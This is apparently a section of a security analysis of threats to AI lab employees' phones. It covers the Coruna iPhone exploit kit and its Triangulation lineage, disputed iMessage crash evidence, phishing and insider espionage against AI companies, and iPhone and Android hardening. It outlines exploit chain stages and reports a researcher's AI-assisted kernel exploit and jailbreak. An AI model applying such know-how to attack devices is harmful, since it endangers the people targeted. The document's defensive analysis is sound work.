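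Williams also had "super user" access, which let him see all the data, activity and logs on the secure network. He needed only a hard drive to take the tools from that network, which an outside attacker could not have reached even with a perfect iPhone exploit. Buying from an insider was also cheaper. Operation Zero paid $1.3 million for parts of eight tools, when it was offering up to $20 million for a single phone exploit. A government that wants an AI lab's model weights could compare the same two options, and if it found a willing employee with enough access, the security of the lab's phones would hardly matter.

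The thefts at Trenchant went unnoticed for two and a half years and were discovered only because the stolen code turned up with a foreign broker. A government that stole model weights for its own use would not need to sell them, so its theft might not be discovered this way.

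## Coruna: the Triangulation exploit code in other hands

In March 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group and iVerify disclosed Coruna, an exploit kit for iPhones that contains an updated version of Triangulation's kernel exploit. The kit's users during 2025 included a surveillance vendor's customer, suspected Russian spies, and criminals in China. Two former L3Harris employees say Trenchant wrote at least part of the kit. If they are right, the attack on Kaspersky may have relied on code from the company Peter Williams stole from.

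### Five chains for four years of iPhones

Coruna attacks phones through web pages, which is why iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) calls it "1-click" and not zero-click.

A script on the page first checks that the visitor has a real iPhone and identifies the model and iOS version. The kit then sends a matching exploit for WebKit (Safari's browser engine) and another that defeats pointer authentication. If both work, it downloads a kernel exploit, a bypass for the Page Protection Layer (PPL) and finally the implant. The kit stops if the phone is in Lockdown Mode or the user is browsing privately.

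Google collected 23 exploits, which form five complete chains. Together they cover iOS 13.0, from September 2019, to iOS 17.2.1, from December 2023.

| What the exploits do | Number | iOS versions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write memory in WebKit | 5 | 13 to 17.2.1 |
| Defeat pointer authentication | 5 | 13 to 17.2.1 |
| Escape the browser's sandbox | 2 | 16.0 to 16.6.1 |
| Take over the kernel | 6 | 13 to 17.2.1 |
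| Bypass the PPL | 5 | 13 to 17.4 |

None of Coruna's 23 exploits targets iMessage. The font exploit that let the Triangulation attackers into phones without a tap from the user therefore seems not to have spread with the rest of the code.

Google could match only 12 of the exploits to published CVE numbers, and it names no iOS version that blocks any of the five that defeat pointer authentication. Coruna does not work on the latest iOS, because an exploit chain fails once Apple has fixed any flaw it relies on. But some of those five might still be useful to an attacker who found a new flaw in WebKit.

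### Three users in one year

In February 2025, Google captured parts of an exploit chain that a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using in highly targeted attacks. The chain used a WebKit flaw that attackers were already exploiting when Apple fixed it in iOS 17.3 on 22 January 2024. The flaw was therefore an n-day, patched more than a year earlier, but the targeted phone still ran iOS 17.2.

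That summer, Google found the same framework on a server that many compromised Ukrainian websites loaded in a hidden frame, including online shops, local services and sites selling industrial equipment. The server sent the exploits only to selected iPhone users in a particular area. Google attributes the attacks to UNC6353, its name for a suspected Russian espionage group. Google collected three of the WebKit exploits before the server went offline and worked with Ukraine's computer emergency response team to clean up the websites.

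By the end of the year, criminals were using the kit on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, most of them about finance. One imitated the cryptocurrency exchange WEEX and used a pop-up to urge visitors to return on an iPhone. Google's list of addresses includes many that look like gambling sites, with "bingo", "spin" or "game" in their names. iVerify's *First Known Mass iOS Attack* (2026) says the criminals mostly used pornography and cryptocurrency sites. They no longer selected victims by location, so any vulnerable iPhone that opened a page could receive the exploits.

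The criminals' implant stole money. It searched notes for phrases such as "bank account" and for the word lists that restore access to a cryptocurrency wallet, and it could read QR codes in stored images. Google also found modules for stealing data from 18 apps, nearly all of them wallets. The implant's log messages are in Chinese, and some look as though a language model wrote them, whereas the comments in the exploits are in native English. Different people almost certainly wrote the implant and the exploits.

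Estimates of the damage are rough. *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones* (Underhill, 2026) puts the number of victims in the thousands for all of 2025. Ward's *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit* reports traffic linked to the kit in the education and government sectors, but traffic alone does not show that an attack succeeded.

The order of the three users reflects when Google caught each one, and others may have had the kit earlier. SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* says Russian state actors used the kit first, but Google had captured it from the surveillance company's customer months before the Ukrainian campaign.

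### How the kit may have changed hands

Google doesn't know how the kit moved from one group to the next. It suspects there is an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits, meaning ones that their first owners have already used.

Attackers could also copy a kit like this from a live attack. The first script contains the key to an encrypted list of components, and the list contains a key for each component. Anyone who recorded an attack and followed the links while they still worked could have decrypted the components sent to the type of phone attacked.

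The criminals accidentally published a debug version of the kit on one of their sites. It still contained the developers' internal names for the exploits, and from it Google learned that the developers probably called the kit Coruna. Attackers normally send victims only the scrambled version, so whoever supplied the criminals had probably bought or stolen files from the developers' side.

### The comparison with Triangulation

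Google's report showed that Coruna exploits two of the Triangulation flaws, the integer overflow in the kernel and the undocumented hardware registers. Boris Larin, who had traced those registers for Kaspersky, said in a company statement that "shared vulnerabilities alone don't prove shared authorship". Kaspersky had published the details of both flaws in 2023, and other researchers had since written their own exploits without seeing the attackers' code.

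He changed his mind after seeing the programs themselves. Some of the malicious links that Google had listed still worked when its report came out, so Kaspersky could download all of Coruna's components and decrypt them. According to Securelist, one of the kit's five kernel exploits is an updated version of the one used in Triangulation. (Google's count of six includes one that only leaks information, which presumably explains the difference.)

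The developers made many small changes to the old exploit. It now identifies the kernel version more precisely, and it checks for iOS 16.5 beta 4, the release that Kaspersky says blocked it. It also checks for iOS 17.2 and for the A17 and M3 chips, which Apple released in late 2023.

Those last checks are useless in this exploit, because it had stopped working months before iOS 17.2 existed. Kaspersky worked out why they are there from the other four kernel exploits, which it had not seen in Triangulation. All five come from the same source code and differ only in the flaws they use. When the developers added support for new phones to the shared code and recompiled everything, the old exploit got that support too.

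Kaspersky says the developers wrote two of the other four after it had disclosed Triangulation. It also found similar code elsewhere in the kit, and concluded that Coruna was an updated version of a framework used "at least to some extent" in Triangulation, rather than a patchwork of exploits from different places. Work on the framework therefore continued for at least six months after June 2023. The developers lost the use of several flaws because of the disclosure, but on iOS 15 and 16 the kit replaces the registers with another PPL bypass, which Google says worked until iOS 17.0.

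The framework is probably much older than Triangulation's first known infections. Its code can request exploits for phones with 32-bit processors, although Kaspersky found no such files in the kit. Apple dropped those phones from iOS in 2017, so the framework's developers would have had little reason to add support for them later.

### How much the shared code proves

Kaspersky's comparison is strong evidence that whoever built Coruna had the source code of the Triangulation exploit. Someone who had only captured the finished exploit could have copied its method, but would have struggled to build four more exploits that share its internal code.

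The shared code is weaker evidence that the same people did the work. Someone who bought or stole the source code could have added the new checks and recompiled it. The two later exploits make this less likely, because writing them required both the skill to exploit new flaws in Apple's kernel and familiarity with the old framework. Larin thinks the original developers carried on, which is the simplest explanation. But the result could look much the same if one of them had taken the code to another company.

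The code is even weaker evidence of who operated Triangulation. In 2025, three groups with no known connection attacked people with the same exploits, and an investigator who relied on the exploits alone would have mistaken the three for one group.

### Claims about who wrote it

iVerify says that Coruna resembles earlier frameworks from developers affiliated with the US government, and that it has "some evidence" that the kit is a leaked American one. Its announcement does not say what the evidence is. The executive summary, dated the same day, is much firmer, listing Coruna's attribution as "Built by the United States". The native English comments that Google found are compatible with this, but would fit a British or Australian developer just as well.

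iVerify compares the case to EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole it and released it publicly, and about four weeks later the WannaCry worm used it to spread around the world. The comparison is a good illustration of how such tools escape, but it is not evidence that Coruna was American.

TechNadu's *US Contractor Trenchant Reportedly Linked to Global iPhone Hacking Toolkit Coruna* reports that two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part. One of them said Coruna was "definitely an internal name of a component". An exact match on such an unusual name would be hard to explain by chance, but the name was already public when they spoke, and no document has emerged to support their recollection.

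Costin Raiu, the former head of Kaspersky's global research team, has said the code names are in Trenchant's style. Several on Google's list are bird names, including bluebird, terrorbird, cassowary and sparrow. This slightly supports the former employees' account, but would be very weak evidence on its own because many programmers name things after birds.

People have wondered whether Williams sold the kit. The show notes for cybersecpods' *Matthias Frielingsdorf on the mysterious Coruna iOS exploit kit discovery*, an interview with an iVerify researcher, describe the connection as a "gut feeling". The timing fits, since Williams was selling Trenchant's code to a Russian broker between 2022 and 2025, and the newest parts of Coruna seem to date from around the end of 2023. His sales could explain how suspected Russian spies got the kit. They less easily explain how the first known user got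 it, because the code would also have had to reach a surveillance vendor by February 2025. This is possible, since brokers resell to each other. However, nobody has publicly identified Coruna as one of the eight items Williams sold.

If Trenchant wrote the Triangulation exploit, the case against the United States would be much stronger, because Trenchant sells to the US government and its close allies. But that would not show which of those governments attacked Kaspersky. The former employees' claim also covers only part of Coruna, and that may not be the part that came from Triangulation.

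A possible connection between Triangulation and Windows spyware came up in July 2026, when Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab published "An Angry Spark, or a Triangle in Disguise?". Malpedia, a malware catalogue, lists the article among its references for *TriangleDB*, the Triangulation implant. The title almost certainly refers to AngrySpark, a Windows backdoor described in Gen Digital's *Chasing an Angry Spark* (2026). Gen Digital found the backdoor on a single computer in Britain in spring 2022. It ran for about a year and then disappeared, and the company does not know who wrote it.

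Like Triangulation, AngrySpark is carefully engineered and has very few known victims. It also deletes itself if it loses contact with its operators for too long, and TriangleDB had a similar timer. Other developers of expensive spyware would want the same feature, so the resemblance proves little. A match in the code would be far more useful, because it would give investigators a second set of tools to compare and a victim outside Russia to ask about.

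### What the spread means for a company

The criminals used the updated exploit about two and a half years after Kaspersky disclosed Triangulation. But within about ten months of Google first capturing Coruna, its use had gone from highly targeted attacks to websites that would infect almost anyone.

By then, Apple's fix for the newest WebKit flaw in the kit was nearly two years old. A company that required a recent version of iOS on every phone with access to its systems was at little risk from Coruna. Personal phones are harder to manage, and an employee may keep an old one as a spare for approving logins.

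Criminals also choose their victims differently from an intelligence service. They might infect an employee by chance and learn only afterwards where that person works. The implant that Google analysed can download further modules, so its operators could go after more than cryptocurrency. Even a company that no government has a reason to spy on therefore cannot assume it is safe from this kind of tool.

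Updates offer less protection if an attacker combines the old framework with a new flaw. Google warns that several groups now have advanced techniques they can reuse with new flaws, and Kaspersky expects more attackers to adopt parts of the kit. An attacker with Coruna's code would still need to find or buy exploits for unpatched flaws, but could skip much of the engineering that once limited such attacks to a few well-funded teams.

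## Evidence that AI company staff are targeted

In June 2025, the phone-security firm iVerify reported that someone might have attacked six iPhones through iMessage, including at least one belonging to a person connected with an AI company. Klepper described the unexplained crashes on these phones. The report seems to be the only public claim of a zero-click attack on an AI company's staff, and Apple rejects it. There is better evidence that spies have targeted such staff by email.

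### Rare crashes in iMessage

iVerify's software collects crash logs from its customers' phones. For iVerify's *What’s in a (Nick)name*, the firm searched logs that nearly 50,000 devices had produced between April 2024 and January 2025. In a few of them, a process called imagent had crashed while handling a "Nickname Update", which an iPhone sends when its owner changes the name or photo they share with contacts. Imagent handles incoming iMessage traffic, so it is an obvious target for a zero-click attack.

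The crashes came from a timing error. Imagent kept nicknames in tables that one part of the program could change while another part was still reading them. If two updates arrived in quick succession, the second could release memory that the first still needed. Attackers can sometimes exploit such an error by placing their own data in the released memory. iVerify located the flaw by comparing iOS 18.2 with iOS 18.3, in which Apple had made the program read from a fixed copy of each table.

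It is unclear whether a stranger could have exploited this. iVerify found that iPhones process Nickname Updates from unknown senders, but in its tests it could send one only after the two devices had been in contact. iVerify did not report reproducing the crash. An attacker would probably have needed another exploit to find where the phone stored the relevant data in memory.

iVerify gives three different figures for how rare the crashes were. Its announcement (iVerify, 2025) puts them at 0.0001% of the crash logs, while its technical report gives "less than 0.001%" in the text and 0.0016% in a table. The table is the most detailed source, and if it is right, the crashes were 16 times as common as the announcement suggests. All three figures are shares of logs, not of phones. Orr (2025), in *iMessage flaw may have allowed for zero-click targeted attacks*, treated the figure as a share of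 devices and put it below 0.002%, but that would be less than one phone in 50,000.

### What each phone showed

According to iVerify, four of the six phones had clear signatures of the Nickname flaw and two showed "clear signs of successful exploitation". Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S.* says three phones had unusual crashes, while NewsNation's *Spyware suspected on iPhones of US, EU political figures* says all six did.

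| Sign | Phones |
|---|---|
| Crash during a Nickname Update | Four according to iVerify, three according to Axios, six according to NewsNation |
| Threat notification from Apple about a month after a crash | At least one, belonging to a senior EU government official |
| Message attachments deleted within seconds of a crash | One |
| Owner reported physical surveillance and odd behaviour by the phone | At least one |
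| "Clear signs of successful exploitation" | Two according to the announcement, but the technical report describes such signs on only one |

The technical report is also more cautious than the announcement. In it, iVerify has only "moderate confidence" that anyone broke into even one phone, and says there is no "smoking gun".

Almost nothing is public about the phone linked to an AI company. The announcement lists "A.I. companies" among the owners' affiliations, while the technical report refers only to technology companies. Axios mentions a single AI company. None of the three names the company, describes the owner's role there, or specifies which of the signs appeared on that phone. It may not have been one of the four phones that had the crash.

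The evidence that China was responsible is also weak. iVerify said that each victim met at least one of three conditions: the Chinese Communist Party had targeted them before, their business was of particular interest to it, or they had campaigned against it. Anyone at a leading AI company would meet the second condition without ever having been attacked. SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* overstates iVerify's statement by reporting that Chinese state hackers had previously targeted all the victims.

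### The deleted attachments

The best forensic evidence comes from one phone, for which the firm had both a backup and system logs. Twenty seconds after the crash, folders that hold message attachments began to change. Within another 19 seconds, 16 of these folders and two containing information about chats had changed. Investigators later found them empty. Attackers had removed traces in this way before, including in Operation Triangulation.

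But Triangulation's attackers had only one attachment to remove, while this phone lost the contents of 16 folders. Some attacks, such as FORCEDENTRY, do use many files. The owner might also have deleted two long conversations. iVerify accepts that the user could have deleted the files in bulk, but considers this less likely because the changes came so soon after the crash and well outside business hours. If the phone had been offline, it might have received several nickname changes and a batch of synchronised deletions when it reconnected, which could explain both the crash and the timing. Nobody is known to have tested this explanation.

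The folders changed in a similar way about 80 days later. iVerify says the deletions followed a crash by exactly 20 seconds "on two occasions", but its published timeline contains only one imagent crash. For the second occasion, it has only a record, dated a day after the first folders changed, that the phone had sent Apple an urgent crash submission. This is much weaker evidence of a repeated attack.

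### Apple's reply and the outside experts

Ivan Krstić, who heads Apple's security engineering, told SecurityWeek that Apple had analysed iVerify's information and strongly disagreed that anyone had attacked Apple's users. He said data from Apple's devices pointed to a "conventional software bug that we identified and fixed in iOS 18.3", and that iVerify had not provided meaningful technical evidence.

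Apple can see far more crashes than iVerify, and it knows why it sent the EU official a threat notification. The notification doesn't contradict Krstić, because Apple could have detected an attack on the official that had nothing to do with nicknames. But Apple has not published the data behind its conclusion, and it might miss a carefully targeted attack. Patrick Wardle, the former NSA employee who commented on Triangulation, told 9to5Mac during an earlier dispute over flaws in the iPhone's Mail app that Apple would be unlikely to find evidence of such an attack.

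iVerify says that several independent experts, including Wardle, vetted its findings. By its account, they were confident that "mobile compromise is real" and happening in the United States. That is a much broader statement than that someone exploited this flaw. NowSecure (2025), another phone-security company, wrote that attackers could use the flaw in a zero-click attack, which is also less than saying that they had.

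iVerify had a commercial interest in such findings and had made a similar claim before. AppleInsider's *Two senior presidential campaign officials' iPhones maybe hacked by Chinese group* describes odd settings changes on two phones. The FBI was investigating them, but nobody had disclosed whether the phones had been hacked. iVerify did publish enough technical detail for others to criticise, and its later work on Coruna concerned a real exploit kit, but it had neither an exploit nor an implant for Nickname.

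### How much the pattern proves

The main evidence for an attack is that such rare crashes appeared only on the phones of likely targets. Its strength depends on how many of the 50,000 phones belonged to such people and how often the bug causes a crash without an attacker. iVerify says the overwhelming majority of its users are ordinary people, but gives no figure.

Suppose 10% of the phones belong to prominent people and four phones crash. If an ordinary bug strikes phones at random, the chance that all four belong to prominent people is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 10,000. An attacker who targets only prominent people would produce this pattern every time, so the pattern is 10,000 times as likely under an attack as under a bug. Someone who initially put the chance of an attack at 1% should raise it to about 99%.

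But prominent people may have more contacts and busier group chats, so their phones may more often receive two updates at almost the same moment. If this makes their phones ten times as likely to crash, prominent people would have about 53% of ordinary crashes while owning 10% of the phones. The chance that four ordinary crashes would all be on their phones is then about 1 in 13, and the same person should raise the estimate only to 12%.

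All the values in this table are assumed or follow from assumed ones, including the initial 1%:

| Phones owned by prominent people | Their risk of an ordinary crash | Chance that four ordinary crashes all hit them | Resulting chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Same as others | 0.01% | 99% |
| 10% | Ten times as high | 8% | 12% |
| 50% | Same as others | 6% | 14% |
| 50% | Ten times as high | 68% | 1.5% |

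A share of 50% is not absurd, because iVerify describes the affected phones as belonging to people at organisations with "a heightened risk profile", and its customers include technology companies, non-profits and government agencies. The share could be even larger if iVerify decided who counted as a likely target only after seeing whose phones had crashed.

The rarity of the crashes is weak evidence of an attack unless we know how often they happen without one. If the bug crashes one phone in 12,500 over ten months, a sample of 50,000 should contain about four such phones without any attacker. Among a billion iPhones, the same rate would produce 80,000, mostly belonging to people a spy would have no reason to target. Apple could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many phones had this crash. If there were almost none outside iVerify's sample, the case for an attack would be strong.

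The calculation leaves out the deleted attachments and the EU official's notification. Both make an attack more likely, but spies would have reason to target a senior official with or without this flaw. An ordinary bug is the more likely explanation for the crashes, mainly because Apple has the data to recognise one. Someone may still have attacked one or two of these people by another route.

The argument over Jeff Bezos's iPhone was similar. In 2019 FTI Consulting, working for Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, concluded with "medium to high confidence" that someone had hacked the phone through a WhatsApp video sent from the Saudi crown prince's account in May 2018. Within hours of the video's arrival, the data leaving the phone had jumped from a daily average of about 430 kilobytes to 126 megabytes. FTI found no spyware, Saudi Arabia denied involvement, and outside researchers objected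 that FTI had not decrypted a file that came with the video, although this should have been possible. Like iVerify, FTI could not show what code had run. It had a suspicious message, which iVerify lacked, but only one phone to examine, while iVerify could compare thousands.

Within days of the Nickname report, Citizen Lab reported stronger evidence from another iMessage case. It had forensic confirmation that someone had used a zero-click exploit to target two European journalists with Graphite, spyware made by the company Paragon. iVerify could not identify the spyware in the Nickname case. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, summarised both cases that month.

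### Phishing emails to OpenAI staff

In May 2024, a group known as SweetSpecter emailed malicious attachments to the work and personal addresses of some OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) says the senders posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. A file called "some problems.zip" contained a shortcut that would have opened a document listing ChatGPT error messages and, in the background, installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets its operator run commands, take screenshots and steal files.

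*Security Brief*, from the email-security company Proofpoint, describes a SugarGh0st campaign that same month against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint did not name the organisation, but the attachment had the same name as the one in OpenAI's account, which also includes an image of the email supplied by Proofpoint. The two reports almost certainly describe one campaign and should not be counted as two cases.

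The targeting is much better established than in the Nickname case, because investigators had the emails and the malware. Proofpoint thought the senders probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, partly because they asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel". It was less sure who they were. Traces in the group's earlier campaigns suggested that its members spoke Chinese, but Proofpoint could not link the attack to a particular state's aims with high confidence. OpenAI called the group a suspected China-based adversary. China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations of hacking (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*).

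Proofpoint also notes that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May on American plans to limit China's access to AI. The timing is weak evidence of the motive. Proofpoint first saw the malicious files the same day, so the senders had probably prepared them before the report appeared.

OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source and found that its security controls had stopped the emails from reaching employees' work accounts. It does not say separately what happened to the emails sent to personal accounts, which company filters normally do not cover.

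SugarGh0st ran on Windows and needed the recipient to open a file, so this was neither a phone attack nor a zero-click one. It was also cheap, since the program is a customised version of an old and widely available tool. The group had some interest in phones. OpenAI found that people using ChatGPT accounts on the same infrastructure had asked for help with code to send text messages to chosen numbers. Such code could deliver phishing links, but nothing suggests that the group had a phone exploit.

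### Spying on AI labs in 2026

Spies are still interested in AI companies, although the publicly known cases involve methods other than zero-click attacks. In October 2026, Proofpoint described a China-aligned group that had impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). The group was trying to get into the cloud accounts of American AI policy experts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee to target AI experts*). It apparently wanted to learn about American AI strategy and regulation (Jones, 2026, *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns*). There is no indication that the group broke into the Anthropic employee's accounts or phone.

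The same month, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of secretly installing a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI dismissed him, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he plugged the device into a television in the room, where executives discussed highly confidential technical and strategic matters. The device was a $13.90 circuit board with a microphone, a camera and Wi-Fi, hidden in toilet paper (Uren, *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident*, 2026). A compromised phone on the table could have recorded the same meetings without anyone having to plant a device in the room.

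*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that people using false identities had applied to work there, and warned that state-backed actors might pressure existing staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence for roles that monitor its own staff. These cases and the 2023 breach of an internal OpenAI forum leave little doubt that outsiders want the labs' secrets and will approach employees to get them.

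As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a zero-click attack on an AI lab employee's phone. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because such an attack can go unnoticed for years, as Triangulation did, and a lab that found one might not announce it. At least one government with access to an iPhone exploit chain has probably tried it against people who build frontier AI models.

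## How well hardened phones resist current attacks

In the best-documented phone attacks of 2025 and 2026, an update would usually have protected the victim. But the attackers mostly targeted older software, so these cases provide little evidence about the newest phones. The best evidence about those phones comes from Calif, a small research company that broke into them in October 2026 with help from AI.

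### What each protection does

An update that fixes one known flaw can break an exploit chain at any stage, but updates don't stop a chain made only of zero-days.

Lockdown Mode, which Apple introduced in 2022, makes an iPhone harder to break into. It blocks most types of message attachment other than some images, video and audio, and it blocks FaceTime calls from strangers. It also turns off several browser features, including a compiler that speeds up JavaScript and that browser exploits often rely on. It would probably have blocked the watch face attachment used to deliver Operation Triangulation. But it doesn't fix flaws in the features it leaves on, and it does little to protect the kernel from an attacker who has already broken into the phone.

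Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) makes it harder for attackers to use a memory error to take control of the phone. It came out in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and relies on memory tagging, in which the phone gives each block of memory a secret number.

Suppose a decoder allocates 32 bytes to hold a picture. The phone marks that block of memory with tag 5 and the next block, which belongs to something else, with tag 9. The decoder's pointer (the stored address of its block) also carries tag 5. If a false length makes the decoder try to write a 33rd byte, that byte would land in the block with tag 9. The tags don't match, so the processor stops the write and the program crashes. The check also catches a program that uses memory after releasing it, because the phone changes a block's tag on release and the old pointer's tag no longer matches.

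A memory tag has only 16 possible values, so a blind guess is right about once in 16 attempts, and two guesses in a row are both right about once in 256. Each wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a record that investigators might find. Tagging cannot catch a write that stays inside one block of memory, or logic errors such as those in FORCEDENTRY's sandbox escape.

Cult of Mac reports that Apple's own research suggests MIE disrupts every publicly known exploit chain, including Coruna and DarkSword. The result is useful, but these chains are not a hard test because their developers wrote them for phones without memory tagging.

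Restarting a phone clears an implant that exists only in memory. Since 2024, iPhones have restarted automatically after three days without being unlocked. This mainly protects seized phones, because a phone in daily use never reaches the limit. An employer could ask staff to restart their phones every morning, which would at least shorten any eavesdropping.

Turning off iMessage closes the route that attackers used in Triangulation and FORCEDENTRY. But messages then go by ordinary text, which is easier to intercept, or through another app. That app may also have flaws, as WhatsApp did in 2019.

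Android's Advanced Protection, which Google introduced in 2025, combines several of these measures in one setting. It blocks apps from unknown sources, restarts a phone that has been locked for three days and turns off Chrome's JavaScript optimiser. On phones with the right hardware, it also turns on memory tagging for apps that support it. No one appears to have published a test of Google Project Zero's Pixel 9 attack against a phone with this setting on.

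### Four recent campaigns

| Campaign | Phones and software | Was a fix available? | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus in Serbia, December 2025 and January 2026 | An iPhone, model not given, apparently older than iOS 18.4.1 | Yes, for about eight months | Updating, turning off iMessage, possibly Lockdown Mode |
| Adverts at Al Jazeera, 2024 and 2025 | At least 45 devices, perhaps including computers; versions unclear | Unclear | Blocking adverts, possibly Lockdown Mode |
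| DarkSword, from November 2025 | iPhones with iOS 18.4 to 18.7 | Not for every flaw until February 2026 | Moving to iOS 26, probably Lockdown Mode |
| APT29, August to October 2026 | iPhones with iOS 16.7 or 18.5; Android phones with Chrome 139 to 145, except 143 | Yes, with some doubt about iOS 16.7 | Updating, probably Lockdown Mode on iPhones |

**Serbia.** Of the four campaigns, only the infection of the Serbian student activist's iPhone is known to have used a message. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) urges people at risk to use Lockdown Mode but doesn't say it would have stopped this exploit. Citizen Lab believes the exploit is blocked by iOS 18.4.1, which fixed an audio-processing flaw that attackers had used against selected people. If NSO's customer used that flaw, Lockdown Mode might not have helped, because it still allows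 some audio.

When a website or app has space for an advert, an automated auction sends information about the viewer and their device to many possible buyers. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) describes how the Israeli company Discover-Tech exploited these auctions. Its platform, Controlium, let spyware companies profile millions of people, identify them, and hack chosen individuals through the adverts they saw. Citizen Lab found with high confidence that spyware from a company called Candiru had infected devices at Al Jazeera, the Qatari news network, in this way.

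*How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (Heer, 2026) quotes a CBC News report that puts the number of devices at 45 or more. These may not all be phones, since *CitizenLab details new spyware triggered by online advertising* (Dent, 2026) notes that the technique also works on computers, and Candiru is best known for its Windows spyware.

Heer calls an ad blocker "mandatory" after this case. Using one is a sensible precaution, but blockers for Safari generally don't remove adverts inside other apps. The spyware vendor Intellexa has a system similar to Discover-Tech's, called Aladdin, according to leaked documents that CyberInsider describes. Aladdin can pick out its target by IP address or advertising identifier.

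The DarkSword kit attacks iPhones through web pages, using six flaws, the first in the JavaScript engine and the last in the kernel. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* says that several of them were zero-days. The kit worked only on iOS 18, and Apple had already released iOS 26 when the known campaigns began. People who had upgraded were therefore safe from the kit, but some who stayed on iOS 18 may have been exposed even if they installed its security updates.

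Some of DarkSword's operators were not experts. A researcher named Albrecht told CyberScoop that nobody had disguised the kit's web code, and that a program on the server was labelled "Dark sword file receiver". Attackers this careless probably couldn't have built the exploits themselves, which suggests that they bought them or were given them.

**APT29.** *Poisoned Source*, published by the French security company Sekoia in November 2026, describes a campaign that used only n-days. Sekoia attributes it with moderate to high confidence to APT29, a group that many researchers link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers planted code on legitimate websites and made working copies of others, including the site of a hotel near British government buildings (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign*). For a week,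 they also controlled a Ukrainian analytics company's tracking script, which put visitors to hundreds of other sites at risk.

The planted code identified each visitor's phone and sent a matching exploit. On iOS 18.5 the exploit was DarkSword, which took messages, passwords, photos and location history. On iOS 16 the attackers took cookies, which may have let them into webmail accounts without a password. On Android they exploited Chrome and a Qualcomm graphics driver, and took browser data and Wi-Fi passwords. They did not try to keep access to the phones, so restarting one afterwards would not have helped.

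Sekoia says vendors had fixed every flaw before the campaign began, but this may not be true for the oldest iPhones. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) checked three of Apple's security notices for iOS 16.7 and found no fix for one of the two flaws in the iOS 16 chain. Apple fixed the other in May 2024, which would normally break the chain. But that flaw bypassed pointer authentication, a check that the iPhone 8 and iPhone X don't have, so attackers may not need it on those phones. Neither model can run anything newer than iOS 16, so an employee's old spare phone could be exposed even with every update installed.

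### Why these cases say little about new iPhones

Nobody found an iPhone with MIE among the victims of these attacks, which is unsurprising. The iPhone 17 came with iOS 26 and cannot run iOS 18, so DarkSword and APT29's two iPhone chains could not have reached a phone with MIE. Neither could the exploit used in Serbia, if Citizen Lab is right about when Apple fixed it. Most of the Al Jazeera infections probably happened before such phones were on sale.

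An attacker who uses old exploits may also have better ones. A spyware operator who finds that a target's phone is eight months out of date has no reason to use a valuable zero-day on it. APT29 could likewise have used n-days to collect data from people who hadn't updated and kept any better exploits for those who had. The campaigns are strong evidence that updating helps, but only weak evidence that an updated phone is safe.

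### Calif and the use of AI

Calif first beat Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on a Mac. One of its researchers found the flaws on 25 April 2026, according to the company's account in Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026). Three people took five days to produce an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* quotes the company as saying that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model "helped identify the bugs and assisted throughout exploit development".

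Cult of Mac compares the five days Calif spent on its exploit with the five years Apple spent building MIE, which makes the protection look weaker than it is. Calif started with an account on the Mac, so it didn't have to break into an app and escape its sandbox, as a remote attacker would. The exploit also changed only data in the kernel, without diverting the code that runs there, and a less skilled attacker might not have found that route.

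At the Hexacon conference in Paris in October, Calif also demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro, then the newest hardware, running iOS 27.0.1. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) calls it the first since iOS 9 to survive a restart on current hardware without help from a computer. Calif used AI models, including Anthropic's, to help with reverse engineering and debugging. The jailbreak also bypassed MIE, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*.

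Calif's post about the conference lists separate demonstrations against the messaging app Signal and against iMessage. It labels the Signal attack "1-click" but doesn't specify whether the iMessage one needed a tap. The jailbreak therefore doesn't prove that a zero-click attack works on the newest iPhone, but it does prove that a small team could get through the later layers of defense, which an attacker has to defeat after any kind of entry.

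Calif repeated the jailbreak on iOS 27.1, and AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026) reported on 24 October that iOS 27.2 would close the flaws. Apple released that version two days later, ten days after the Paris demonstration. Owners who updated promptly were exposed only briefly after Calif showed the flaws publicly, but anyone who had already found them in secret could have exploited them for longer.

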